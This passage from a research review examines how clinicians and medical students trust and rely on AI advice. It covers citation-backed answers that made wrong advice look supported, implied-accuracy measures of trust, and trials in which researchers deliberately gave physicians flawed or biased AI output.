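People's ratings of a whole system may also be slow to change as they see how it performs. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 members of the British public to each assess 15 AI predictions about skin lesions. Participants received one of five sets of cases, which differed in how often the AI was right. They rated each prediction from 0 to 100, and rated the whole system before and after the task using the 30-item version of the Trust in AI Scale.

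The set of cases participants saw explained 6.4% of the variance in their average case-by-case trust, but only 0.2% of the variance in their final rating of the system. The average rating of the system barely changed, from 3.93 out of 5 before the task to 3.89 after it.

Case-by-case ratings also have problems. Participants in that study never learned which predictions were right, but they saw a score for each prediction's likely reliability. The 6.4% may therefore reflect differences in the displayed scores as much as differences in accuracy. Participants also hardly distinguished between trusting a prediction, finding it trustworthy and thinking it accurate, since the three ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.93. Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases.

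These participants were laypeople, and dermatologists may notice more. Still, the results suggest that a dermatologist's overall rating may largely reflect their attitude before the study rather than summarize 24 separate assessments.

### Propensity to trust and experience

Küper and colleagues measured propensity to trust technology with six statements about technology in general, such as "Technology is reliable". Dermatologists who scored higher reported more trust in this particular system, and through that trust they relied on it more. For each extra point of propensity, this added trust accounted for a 2.5-percentage-point increase in RAIR and a 3.0-point decrease in RSR. Lee and See had suggested that people with high general trust might be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, but in this study dermatologists with high general trust were more open to the system's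 advice, including when it was wrong.

Dermatologists with more years in practice trusted the system less, adopted less of its right advice and kept more of their own right answers. The part of this association mediated by trust is small, at about 0.1 percentage points less RAIR and 0.1 points more RSR per year of practice, or about 2 points each over 20 years.

Küper and colleagues interpret the higher RSR as a sign that experienced physicians were less likely to be misled. That is true, but these physicians were also less likely to be corrected, as one would expect if they simply paid less attention to the AI. Years of experience did not correlate significantly with accuracy before or after the advice. The 62 dermatologists with up to five years' experience gained 0.7 points from the advice and the other 161 gained 1.1, a difference that could easily be chance.

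Knowledge and caution can vary separately in other tasks too. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 laypeople decide whether groups of words contained a given theme, with or without AI help. Those who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but did not need more or less evidence before saying yes. Among the dermatologists, those with more years of experience were more cautious towards the AI but not measurably better at judging the lesions. Benk and Miller measured a different kind of caution, namely how much evidence people needed to accept a theme rather than to accept advice.

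Three other characteristics did not measurably predict trust or reliance: interest in using technology, a sense of control over it, and enjoyment of demanding mental work. The researchers had planned to test all the characteristics in one model, but it fitted the data poorly, so they analysed each one separately. The results for experience could therefore partly reflect age or anything else that changes over a career. As in the vignette study, participants rated their trust after making their decisions, so the decisions may have influenced trust rather than the reverse.

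## Citations that made wrong answers look supported

Küper and colleagues had only one trust rating from each dermatologist to compare with 24 decisions. Chanda and colleagues asked for a judgement on every case, just before the physician's final decision. They showed physicians an AI answer with the passages it cited and asked whether each passage supported the answer, rather than asking about trust.

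How well supported an answer seems to clinicians is a plausible proxy for how much they trust it, because citations are often the only evidence they can inspect. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study, physicians described checking a model's references to assure themselves of its accuracy, which gave them a sense of security.

### How the system found its sources

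The system, called CORA, answered the study's questions from 72 European dermatology guidelines and a textbook. One language model plans the search and retrieves the 50 passages closest in meaning to the question. If it judges the evidence insufficient for an answer, it rewrites the query to fill the gap and searches again, for up to three rounds. A ranking program passes the best ten passages to a second language model, Llama-4 Scout, which chooses an answer and lists the passages it used.

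The 46 physicians worked in dermatology in 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and marked each cited passage "Supports" or "Does not support", and finally kept or changed their own answer. They never learned whether CORA was right. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that a source's reputation could not affect the ratings. They also reminded physicians, above every rating, to judge the support separately from whether they believed the answer.

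Chanda and colleagues drew questions only from the 45.5% of the pool for which the model that searched for evidence had rated it sufficient. Every wrong answer in the study had therefore passed an automatic check meant to catch weak evidence.

### 110 corrections and 23 reversals

Physicians were right in 70.8% of cases alone and 82.6% with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Combining these totals with the study's reliance figures gives the full breakdown:

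| First answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 |

When the physicians were initially wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer in 110 of 171 cases (RAIR, 64.3%). When they were initially right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases (RSR, 64.6%). The two rates add up to 129%, well above the 100% expected if the physicians had switched equally often whether CORA was right or wrong, so they could tell right advice from wrong to some extent. They were still less accurate than CORA, which was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%), so they fail Schemmer and colleagues' stricter test of appropriate reliance.

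Only 17 of the 23 reversals followed wrong advice. In the other six, physicians gave up a right answer that CORA had also given, perhaps because they misread a passage or clicked the wrong option.

Everyone answered alone first, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking about the question twice, as Chanda and colleagues acknowledge. But if a second look were enough to correct many errors, physicians should also have corrected some of the 44 errors they made on questions CORA got wrong, and the bottom row of the table shows that they corrected none. Those questions were probably harder, and CORA's wrong answer may have interfered, but the advice still seems a much likelier source of the corrections than second thoughts.

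### A useful sign that also accompanied errors

Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. When a majority judged that at least one passage supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time. When they did not, it was right 65.8% of the time. In numbers of questions:

| | At least one passage looked supportive | No passage did | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 143 | 25 | 168 |
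| CORA wrong | 11 | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 154 | 38 | 192 |

When a passage looked supportive, 11 of 154 answers were wrong (about one in 14), compared with one in three when none did. Those 11 still made up 46% of all wrong answers, because CORA made only 24 errors in total.

The next table shows what physicians did when either their answer or CORA's was right, but not both. An answer counts as supported or unsupported based on each physician's own ratings.

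| | No passage looked supportive | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a wrong answer seemed to have a source behind it, and in 2 of 25 cases when it didn't. Chanda and colleagues call this pattern grounding miscalibration, meaning that apparent support from evidence does not reliably indicate whether an answer is correct.

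Support made physicians more willing to switch to CORA's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. With support, they switched to 77% of CORA's right answers, and when CORA was wrong, they gave up 65% of their own right answers. Without support, the shares were 34% and 8%. In signal detection terms, their reluctance to accept advice (c) dropped from 0.9 to −0.6 with support. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) was also lower with support, at 0.3 instead of 1.0, though that comparison is uncertain because there were few cases of wrong advice.

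Switching was reasonable for the physicians, who could see that CORA disagreed with them and seemed to have evidence, but not whether it was right. CORA was right in 121 (84%) of the 144 such disagreements in the table. Switching corrected 93 errors and introduced 15, so a physician would regret the policy as a whole only if they considered a new error more than six times as bad as an uncorrected one.

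Physicians lost more correct answers by doubting CORA than by believing it. They left 61 errors uncorrected when CORA was right, and gave up 17 right answers when it was wrong. When they disagreed with CORA and no passage appeared to support CORA's answer, it was still right two-thirds of the time, but physicians usually kept their own answer.

The 15 reversals still matter, because a hospital that asks a physician to review AI advice is counting on the physician to catch its errors, and in these cases the review failed. Unlike random errors, they may also be avoidable. Chanda and colleagues suspect that the misleading passages were on the right topic, such as the right disease or drug, but lacked the fact that would settle the question. A reader who noticed that this fact was missing could have kept the right answer without giving up the 93 corrections.

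In *Verifiable by Construction* (September 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues had 14 language models answer 222 questions from heart and diabetes guidelines and back every claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 supplied accurate quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but they fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5.4's quotations fully supported 75.6% of its claims. Most of the shortfall came from quotations that supported only part of a claim. A physician who had to choose between "Supports" and "Does not support" would have no good way to rate these. Incomplete quotations also don't imply that an answer is wrong. A further search of the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had already read raised its share of fully supported claims to 85.1%.

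### Did the passages persuade, or did persuaded physicians approve the passages?

Perceived support is narrower than trust. Physicians can trust a system and still find a cited passage irrelevant, or find the passage convincing but trust their own training more. In the disagreements above, physicians changed to CORA's right answer or abandoned their own right one in 75% of cases when they perceived support and 25% when they didn't. Perceived support therefore predicts reliance well, but not perfectly.

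The direction of influence is also uncertain, because Chanda and colleagues measured perceived support rather than assigning it. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so someone already half convinced could have read a vague passage generously. Someone unsure of their own first answer might both find more support and switch more readily. The reminder to judge support independently should reduce this problem, but there is no way to know by how much.

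The existing public data could narrow down the explanation. Several physicians rated the same passages, so an analyst could predict each physician's decision from the other physicians' ratings. If physicians abandoned right answers more often when their colleagues had also found the passages supportive, private doubts could not be the whole explanation. Even then, a wrong answer might have persuaded all of them simply because it sounded plausible. The test should use the ratings for whole questions, because physicians agreed more about those than about single passages, where agreement was only weak to moderate.

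The comparison of resistance to wrong advice uses 48 of the 736 decisions, and only 23 of those 48 had perceived support. The 95% confidence interval for the 35% runs from 17% to 53%. But chance alone is a poor explanation for the 57-point gap, because it would produce one that large less than once in 10,000 times if the decisions were independent.

Several physicians could make a mistake on the same question, so their errors were not independent. The published intervals account for differences between physicians but not between questions. Only 11 of the 192 questions with three raters had wrong answers that looked supported to most of the raters. With so few, two or three unusually misleading passages could account for much of the result.

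The exam keys matter for the same reason. Chanda and colleagues write that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers. That holds only if the key was right, and a guideline could have changed since the exam. A panel of dermatologists could check 11 questions fairly quickly.

### Whether citations cause reliance

Every physician saw citations, so the study compares citations that looked supportive with citations that didn't, but can't show the effect of having citations rather than none. Overall, physicians kept 65% of their right answers when given wrong advice. Citations made them easier to mislead if they would have kept 80% without any, but protected them, despite the 15 reversals, if they would have kept 50%.

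A version of CORA without citations would have been a fair comparison because the two versions would have given answers of nearly equal quality. Retrieval raised Llama 4's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points on the full set of 2,207 exam questions with sufficient evidence.

Comparisons of different chatbots don't show whether citations themselves increase trust. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists preferred a chatbot that linked each answer to an exact guideline passage over ChatGPT, including for trust. That chatbot's recommendations were also right more often, 73% of the time against 50% for ChatGPT, so the urologists may have trusted it for its sources, its accuracy or both. The same uncertainty applies to the physicians in the 315-case study who preferred a model's reasoning because it cited guidelines.

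Experiments with the general public have randomly varied the citations shown with answers. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers with citations got higher ratings than answers without them, but five citations did not raise ratings more than one. Some participants saw random links taken from other people's questions, and these answers got lower ratings than answers with relevant links.

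Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found that trust depended even less on the quality of the references. They showed AI search results to 4,927 American adults, and references raised trust by the same amount whether they were valid or broken and invented. The increase was not significant for the questions about healthcare and vaccines, so it may not carry over to medicine, even among laypeople.

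Both experiments measured stated trust, and neither separated right answers from wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the two and recorded participants' decisions. Their 308 participants answered hard factual questions with access to AI answers. The researchers had made each AI answer right or wrong, and showed it with or without three clickable sources.

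| | Agreed with right AI answer | Agreed with wrong AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer with sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |

In Kim and colleagues' study, sources reduced over-reliance by 10 points. These sources differed from the ones the physicians saw, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. They were real and mostly accurate, so anyone who opened one could find that it contradicted a wrong answer, and 45 participants wrote that they had changed their answer for that reason. Similarly, the physicians who saw no support for a wrong answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. CORA's wrong answers came with the passages that the model had used to reach them, which are more likely to seem to support those answers.

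The two studies are compatible if citations reduce over-reliance when they expose an error and increase it when they hide one. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds some support for the first effect. Its citations showed the steps a chatbot took to calculate a figure about website visits. In an experiment with 90 laypeople, participants rated wrong figures as less accurate when they could see these steps than when they saw only program code or no explanation.

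*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the decision at hand. Li and Aral's invalid references pointed to sources that did not exist. CORA's passages were real, so its physicians had to judge whether they supported the claim, which takes more reading and knowledge. In a dermatology study of nearly 800 people, described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, wrong but fluent AI explanations had much less influence on people with more clinical training, though they still had some. The lay experiments may therefore overstate how much citations influence physicians.

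### Varying correctness and citation quality separately

Chanda and colleagues could only observe whether the AI's recommendations were right and what evidence came with them, so they propose an experiment that would assign both. Researchers would prepare right and wrong recommendations and pair each with passages that support it, passages that only match its topic, passages that contradict it, or no passages.

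| Evidence shown | With a right recommendation | With a wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Truly supports it | Does good evidence help physicians correct errors? | Possible only if the source itself is wrong |
| Matches the topic only | Does the look of evidence help as much? | Does the look of evidence mislead? |
| Contradicts it | Do physicians reject good advice? | Do physicians notice the conflict? |
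| None | Baseline | Baseline |

The most important comparison is in the right-hand column, between wrong advice with passages that only match the topic and wrong advice with no passages. If physicians abandon more right answers in the first case, apparent support causes over-reliance. The same comparison in the middle column would show how many corrections depend on apparent support. The cell for wrong advice with passages that establish the answer is harder to fill, because a true passage cannot establish a false answer. The researchers would have to use an outdated or invented source, and a physician who followed it would be making a different mistake.

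Such a study would not need to be much larger than the original. If 46 physicians each answered 16 questions and the AI gave wrong advice on half of them, they would make 368 decisions with wrong advice. In the original study, physicians' first answers were right in 52% of such cases (48 of 92), so about 190 decisions would count towards RSR, or about 48 for each kind of evidence. That is enough to detect a difference of roughly 30 percentage points, about half the observed gap. However, the AI would be wrong half the time, and physicians might notice and start to distrust it.

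Dropping the support ratings for some of the physicians would also be worthwhile. Chanda and colleagues made everyone judge every passage before continuing, and few people read that carefully by choice. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants checked the citations for fewer than 10% of the answers that had them, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. Busy clinicians may also leave sources unchecked, and would then be reacting to the presence of a citation without knowing what the source contains.

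## Inferring trust from how medical students revise their probabilities

Chanda and colleagues showed citations to every physician, so they had no comparison group. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, randomly assigned medical students to receive AI advice with or without a written explanation. They also measured trust without asking about it, by using how far each student revised their beliefs after the advice to calculate how accurate the student must have thought the AI was.

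The 257 students were in their fourth to sixth year at a medical school affiliated with a large hospital in Wuhan. Each worked through 15 short cases from a bank of 817 exam questions, choosing the right drug out of five. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written advice for all 817 questions, and 73.4% of it was right. Half the students saw a single recommendation, while the other half saw the AI's top two drugs with probabilities, such as 70% for atorvastatin and 30% for fenofibrate. About half of each group also saw an explanation.

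### Three tasks for each case

Students first spread 100 percentage points over the five drugs according to how likely each was to be right. They then saw a certainty score, the sum of the squares of their five probabilities. The score is 0.2 for an even spread and 1 if all the points are on one drug. Students predicted how the advice would change this score, then read the advice and spread their points again.

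Each task paid up to 2 yuan (about 28 US cents). For the two sets of probabilities, the rule was:

payment = 2 − sum over the five drugs of (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the right drug and 0 for the others. Suppose a student believes that drug B has a 70% chance of being right and drug E a 30% chance. Reporting those probabilities earns 1.82 yuan if B is right and 1.02 if E is, or 1.58 on average. Claiming 100% for B earns 2 yuan if B is right and nothing if E is, or 1.40 on average. A 50–50 split earns 1.50 either way. A student who cares only about the average payment therefore does best by reporting what they believe.

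The payment for the prediction could work against this. Students earned more if the final certainty they reported matched their prediction, so a student who had predicted near-total certainty and then had doubts might gain by hiding them. The strength of this incentive depends on the exact payment formula, which the paper does not give.

### From a revision to an implied accuracy

Suppose the AI names the right drug with probability μ, and when it is wrong it is equally likely to name any of the other four. If drug B is right, the AI names B with probability μ. If another drug is right, it names B with probability (1 − μ) ÷ 4. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, then gives:

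odds on B after the advice = odds on B before × μ ÷ [(1 − μ) ÷ 4]

A student who gives B a 30% chance has odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.43. If the student thinks the AI is 73% accurate, its recommendation of B multiplies those odds by 0.73 ÷ 0.0675, or 10.8. The new odds are 4.6, a probability of 82%.

Implied accuracy comes from running this calculation backwards. If the student moves from 30% to 95%, the odds rise from 0.43 to 19, a factor of 44. The accuracy that would justify the revision is:

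implied accuracy = factor ÷ (factor + 4) = 44 ÷ 48 = 92%

Large revisions can be less excessive than they look. Khanna and colleagues illustrate their measure with a student who moves from 30% to 85%. They put the implied accuracy at about 85%, but their own formula gives 77%, because someone who judges the AI's accuracy correctly should move to 82%.

The preregistration, *Belief Updating under AI Advice* (Khanna, 2025), lists the size of revisions, the quadratic score of the final probabilities, and the match between predicted and actual certainty as planned outcomes. It does not list implied accuracy.

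### What the explanations changed

| | AI right, no explanation | AI right, explanation | AI wrong, no explanation | AI wrong, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Final probability on the right drug** | | | | |
| All students | 87.4% | 93.7% | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| Single recommendation | 89.0% | 95.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% | 91.7% | 18.2% | 11.6% |
| **Implied accuracy** | | | | |
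| All students | 83.9% | 88.2% | 75.8% | 79.2% |
| Single recommendation | 90.2% | 94.5% | 80.0% | 78.6% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 77.7% | 81.9% | 71.7% | 79.7% |

Explanations raised the probability students assigned to the correct drug by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. This is the study's firmest result because students were randomly assigned to see explanations and the comparison doesn't depend on a theory of how people should revise their probabilities. In a model that accounts for differences between students, the drop when the AI was wrong is 4.4 points, with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero (0.3 to 8.6). Explanations also made students more certain after wrong advice, raising their average certainty score from 0.840 to 0.886.

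The AI was right in nearly three-quarters of cases, so explanations helped by 3.3 points on balance. If the two effects stayed the same, explanations would do more harm than good only with an AI that was right less than 44% of the time.

Khanna and colleagues argue that showing probabilities makes explanations more dangerous, because the harm from explained wrong advice was 6.6 points when students saw probabilities and 3.1 when they saw a single recommendation. That difference could easily be due to chance. Students who saw probabilities also did better on the cases the AI got wrong, whether or not they saw an explanation, perhaps because the AI's second suggestion was sometimes right. The paper's breakdowns by format also give different counts of wrong advice, 1,028 in one and 1,156 in another.

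### Why trust should be higher when the AI is right

Khanna and colleagues conclude that students treated AI that gave explanations as 15.2 percentage points more accurate than it was. They compare the AI's average accuracy of 73% with the 88.2% accuracy implied by students' probability revisions on cases where the AI was right. But someone with medical knowledge should trust the AI more on those cases than on cases where it was wrong.

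Suppose an AI gets 90% of 60 easy cases right and 50% of 40 hard cases right, which makes 54 easy cases and 20 hard ones. A perfectly calibrated student who can tell easy cases from hard ones estimates the AI's accuracy at 90% on the easy cases and 50% on the hard ones. The student's estimates average 79% over the 74 cases where the AI is right and 59% over the 26 where it is wrong. Comparing the 79% with the AI's overall accuracy of 74% would make this student look too trusting.

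Pooling right and wrong advice avoids the problem. The average implied accuracy was then about 86% with explanations and 82% without, while the AI was right 73% of the time. Students seem to have overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 12 points with explanations and 8 points without, so explanations account for only about a third of the 12-point excess.

The same figures count against the paper's claim that explanations impaired students' ability to tell good advice from bad. Khanna and colleagues base this claim on the size of revisions, which explanations increased more for wrong advice than for right advice. But students started further from the AI's answer when it was wrong, so they had more room to revise. Implied accuracy adjusts for the starting point. By that measure, the gap between right and wrong advice was 8 points without explanations and 9 with them, so explanations raised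 trust in both about equally and barely changed students' ability to tell them apart.

### The excess on wrong advice

Medical knowledge cannot explain the 79.2% trust in wrong advice in the same way. The calibrated student in the example places 59% trust in wrong advice, well below the AI's average accuracy of 73%. Comparing 79.2% with 73% therefore understates the excess trust.

The formula could still have inflated the figure. If a student gives a drug a 0% chance and raises it to 5% after the AI recommends it, the implied accuracy is 100%, because under Bayes' rule, evidence that is less than certain cannot raise a probability of zero. This would mostly happen when the AI recommended a wrong drug that the student had ruled out. Recalculating the figure without these cases would show how much they affect it.

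People's revisions also depend on their starting point in a way that Bayes' rule does not predict. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) collected 60,252 revisions from 377 American adults, who judged from photographs whether people were over 21. An AI that was right 76% of the time then told them which answer was more likely. When participants had put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less and the AI contradicted them, their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. Estimates that started between 40% and 50% moved only 8 points.

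With two possible answers instead of five, the 4 in the formula for implied accuracy becomes 1. The first of these revisions then implies that the AI is about 95% accurate, and the second, for someone starting at 45%, implies 58%. Participants were judging the same AI, so implied accuracy can vary widely without a corresponding difference in trust. Medical students who started out fairly sure that the AI's wrong answer was wrong would have high implied accuracies if they revised their probabilities in the same way.

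A simpler check, which avoids averaging implied accuracies, uses the cases in which the medical students' first choice was right and the AI was wrong. An earlier draft, *AI Transparency Paradox* by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports that students in these cases initially gave the right drug a 79.9% probability. After the wrong advice, they gave it 35.7% without an explanation and 21.3% with one. The advice alone lowered the probability by 44 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 14.

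A student who believed the AI was 73% accurate should have lowered the probability of the right drug to 54% if the remaining 20% was spread evenly over the other four drugs, or to 27% if it was all on the drug the AI recommended. The students who saw explanations went below 27%. However, 27% is the lowest reasonable probability only when the AI makes a single recommendation. If the AI made two suggestions and neither was the right drug or a similar one, a student could reasonably go lower.

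### When students and the AI fail on the same cases

The formula also assumes that the AI's errors are independent of the student's, but they were not. The published averages imply that students' first choices were right in about 61% of the cases the AI got right and only 32% of those it got wrong.

This overlap gives students a reason to defer more to the AI when it disagrees with them. When their first choice was right, the AI disagreed with it only about 16% of the time, not 27%, so a disagreement is stronger evidence of a student's error than the AI's overall accuracy suggests. A student who knew this should revise after a disagreement roughly as though the AI were 79% accurate. In the check above, that would lower the expected figure from 54% to 47% and the floor from 27% to 21%.

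The 21.3% among students who saw explanations is then just within the range that Bayes' rule allows, but only if nearly all their remaining probability was already on the AI's wrong answer, which is hard to believe of every student. The 35.7% among students without explanations is easier to defend, since a wrong answer that the AI gives may well have seemed plausible to the students too. The evidence for over-reliance is therefore strongest where students knew the right drug and a wrong recommendation came with an explanation.

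When the AI agrees with a student, the overlap has the opposite effect, because shared mistakes make agreement less reassuring. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) used radiologists' readings to estimate how likely a finding was given both the radiologist's own probability and the AI's, without assuming that the two were independent. The radiologists' behaviour fitted a model in which they treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

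### What students knew about the AI

Khanna and colleagues assume in their model that students knew the AI was 73% accurate, but the instructions said only that its accuracy was above 70%. Most people would probably take that to mean a little above 70%, but a student who thought every value from 70% to 100% equally likely would expect 85%, almost exactly the average implied accuracy with explanations.

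Students also learned the right answer after each case, although the paper describes the decisions as one-shot. Over 15 cases, the typical student would see the AI get 11 right, but any number from 8 to 14 would not be unusual. Students who saw it get 14 right had good reason to think it was more than 73% accurate.

A precise figure for the AI's accuracy might have made little difference. Kovach and colleagues told half their participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time and gave the rest no information about its accuracy. At the end, the informed group put the AI's accuracy at 68.2% on average and the uninformed group put it at 67.0%. The two groups also revised their estimates in much the same way.

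The simplest remedy would be to ask students how accurate they think the AI is and compare their answers with what their revisions imply. Physicians can also overestimate an AI's accuracy when asked directly. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, the physicians who were asked to assess the AI estimated its accuracy at about 30% above the true figure.

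### Compared with rating scales

This method has several advantages over asking people to rate their trust from 1 to 5. It expresses trust in the same unit as accuracy, so 86% can be compared directly with 73%, whereas a rating of 4 has no known equivalent in accuracy. It gives a value for nearly every case, and students lose money if they misreport their beliefs. Unlike RAIR and RSR, it also captures revisions that don't change which drug the student chooses.

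However, the calculation of implied accuracy assumes that the AI's errors fall evenly on the four wrong drugs. This is doubtful for exam questions, which usually include one especially tempting wrong answer. If half the AI's errors fell on that answer, its recommendation of that drug would deserve only half the weight the formula gives it, and following it would be a worse mistake than the implied accuracy suggests.

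The formula fits the two-drug format worst. For a student who fully accepts the AI's advice and adopts its split of 70% and 30%, the formula gives an implied accuracy of 47% if they started with 40% on each of those two drugs, but 84% if they started with 10% on each. This matters because the rise in implied accuracy for wrong advice came only from this format, where explanations raised it by 8 points. With a single recommendation, explanations lowered it slightly.

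The proposed cause of over-reliance is also an assumption. Khanna and colleagues argue that GPT-4o's explanations were equally convincing whether its advice was right or wrong, but nobody rated how convincing they were. Physicians who did not know which advice was right could have rated them.

### From students to clinicians

The paper calls its student participants physicians throughout, and suggests that busy practitioners would be even more susceptible to explanations. Other evidence on this is mixed. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, as in the Wuhan study, but correct ones did not significantly improve it.

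Greater ability did not clearly protect the students in Wuhan from trusting the AI's wrong answers. In the earlier draft, abler students credited these answers with 2 to 4 points more accuracy than weaker students did, depending on the format and whether there was an explanation, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The abler students' initial probabilities may have been further from the wrong answer, which raises implied accuracy.

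Practising doctors have shown more resistance to AI. In the dermatology study by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), which Columbia DBMI described, experienced primary care physicians benefited from AI help whether or not the AI was right. The 227 professional radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues tested gave the AI too little weight, although its predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of them. They moved towards the AI's probabilities, but their average performance did not improve. Reading X-rays is very different from answering exam questions about drugs, and the radiologists' AI gave probabilities without written reasons, so experience may not explain why the radiologists and students differed. Still, the students' tendency to overestimate the AI's accuracy is not a safe estimate of what specialists would do.

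## Trials with planted errors and with accuracy warnings

The medical students in Wuhan saw errors that GPT-4o had made by itself, but Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors in the same model's advice to physicians in Pakistan. They recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using language models and evaluating their output. Each physician had 75 minutes for six vignettes, for a total of 264 cases. The physicians could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them, and could also use conventional reference sources. Half were randomly assigned to get unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes.

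Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

These scores combine several parts of each answer, so they are not the percentage of diagnoses that were correct. According to the trial's preregistration, *Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025), physicians earned points for naming up to three plausible diagnoses, listing findings for and against each one, choosing a top diagnosis, and proposing next steps. The top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice (about 119 of 132) and 76.1% of cases with flawed advice (about 100 of 132).

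The 14-point gap probably understates the effect of a planted error, because it is an average over six vignettes and both groups received the same advice on three of them. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those physicians, the gap among them was about 40 points on the flawed vignettes. However, physicians who noticed an error may have also become warier of correct advice and scored lower on the other vignettes. In that case, the gap on the flawed vignettes was less than 28 points.

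### Harm done and help withheld

The comparison group had error-free advice, and no group worked without advice. As in the first X-ray experiment, the gap therefore combines the harm from wrong advice with the lost benefit of correct advice. On the flawed vignettes, the gap was about 28 points, from 85% to 57%. If the physicians would have scored 80% on them without ChatGPT, harm accounts for 23 of those points, but if they would have scored only 57%, it accounts for none. Lost benefit could well be a large share of the gap because language models are good at listing diagnoses, findings and next steps, and the scoring would have given physicians points for copying an error-free list.

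The whole gap is the right figure for a hospital choosing between an accurate chatbot and a less accurate one, but a hospital deciding whether to introduce a chatbot at all needs to know how its physicians perform without one.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They diagnosed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. One biased model, according to OR Manager (2023), predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

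| | Accuracy | Change from the unaided baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard AI | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with explanation | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanation | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

When the AI gave no explanations, clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study were 14.2 points less accurate with the biased AI than with the standard one. The baseline shows that 11.3 of those points, or four-fifths, were harm from the biased AI, and the rest was help from the standard AI. Qazi and colleagues compared flawed advice only with error-free advice, which doesn't separate harm from lost help. The split may be different for their physicians, because Jabbour and colleagues' standard AI made mistakes and so could help less than error-free advice.

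The Hospitalist reports that the unaided vignettes always came first, so practice or fatigue could have changed clinicians' accuracy by the later vignettes, apart from any effect of the AI. If practice alone would have raised accuracy by 3 points, the standard AI did not help and the biased AI lowered accuracy by about 14 points. If fatigue alone would have lowered accuracy by 3 points, the standard AI raised it by about 6 points and the biased AI lowered it by about 8. The size of both effects is therefore uncertain, but only a large fatigue effect could account for all of the harm attributed to the biased AI.

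The explanations were heat maps on the chest X-rays, and with the biased model they highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the illness. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the predictions. But the explanations recovered only 2.3 of the lost points, a gain that could be due to chance. The biased model's errors followed a pattern, which people need to tell wrong advice from right, but the clinicians saw only three examples of it. Two-thirds of them also didn't know that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

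### No trust rating in either trial

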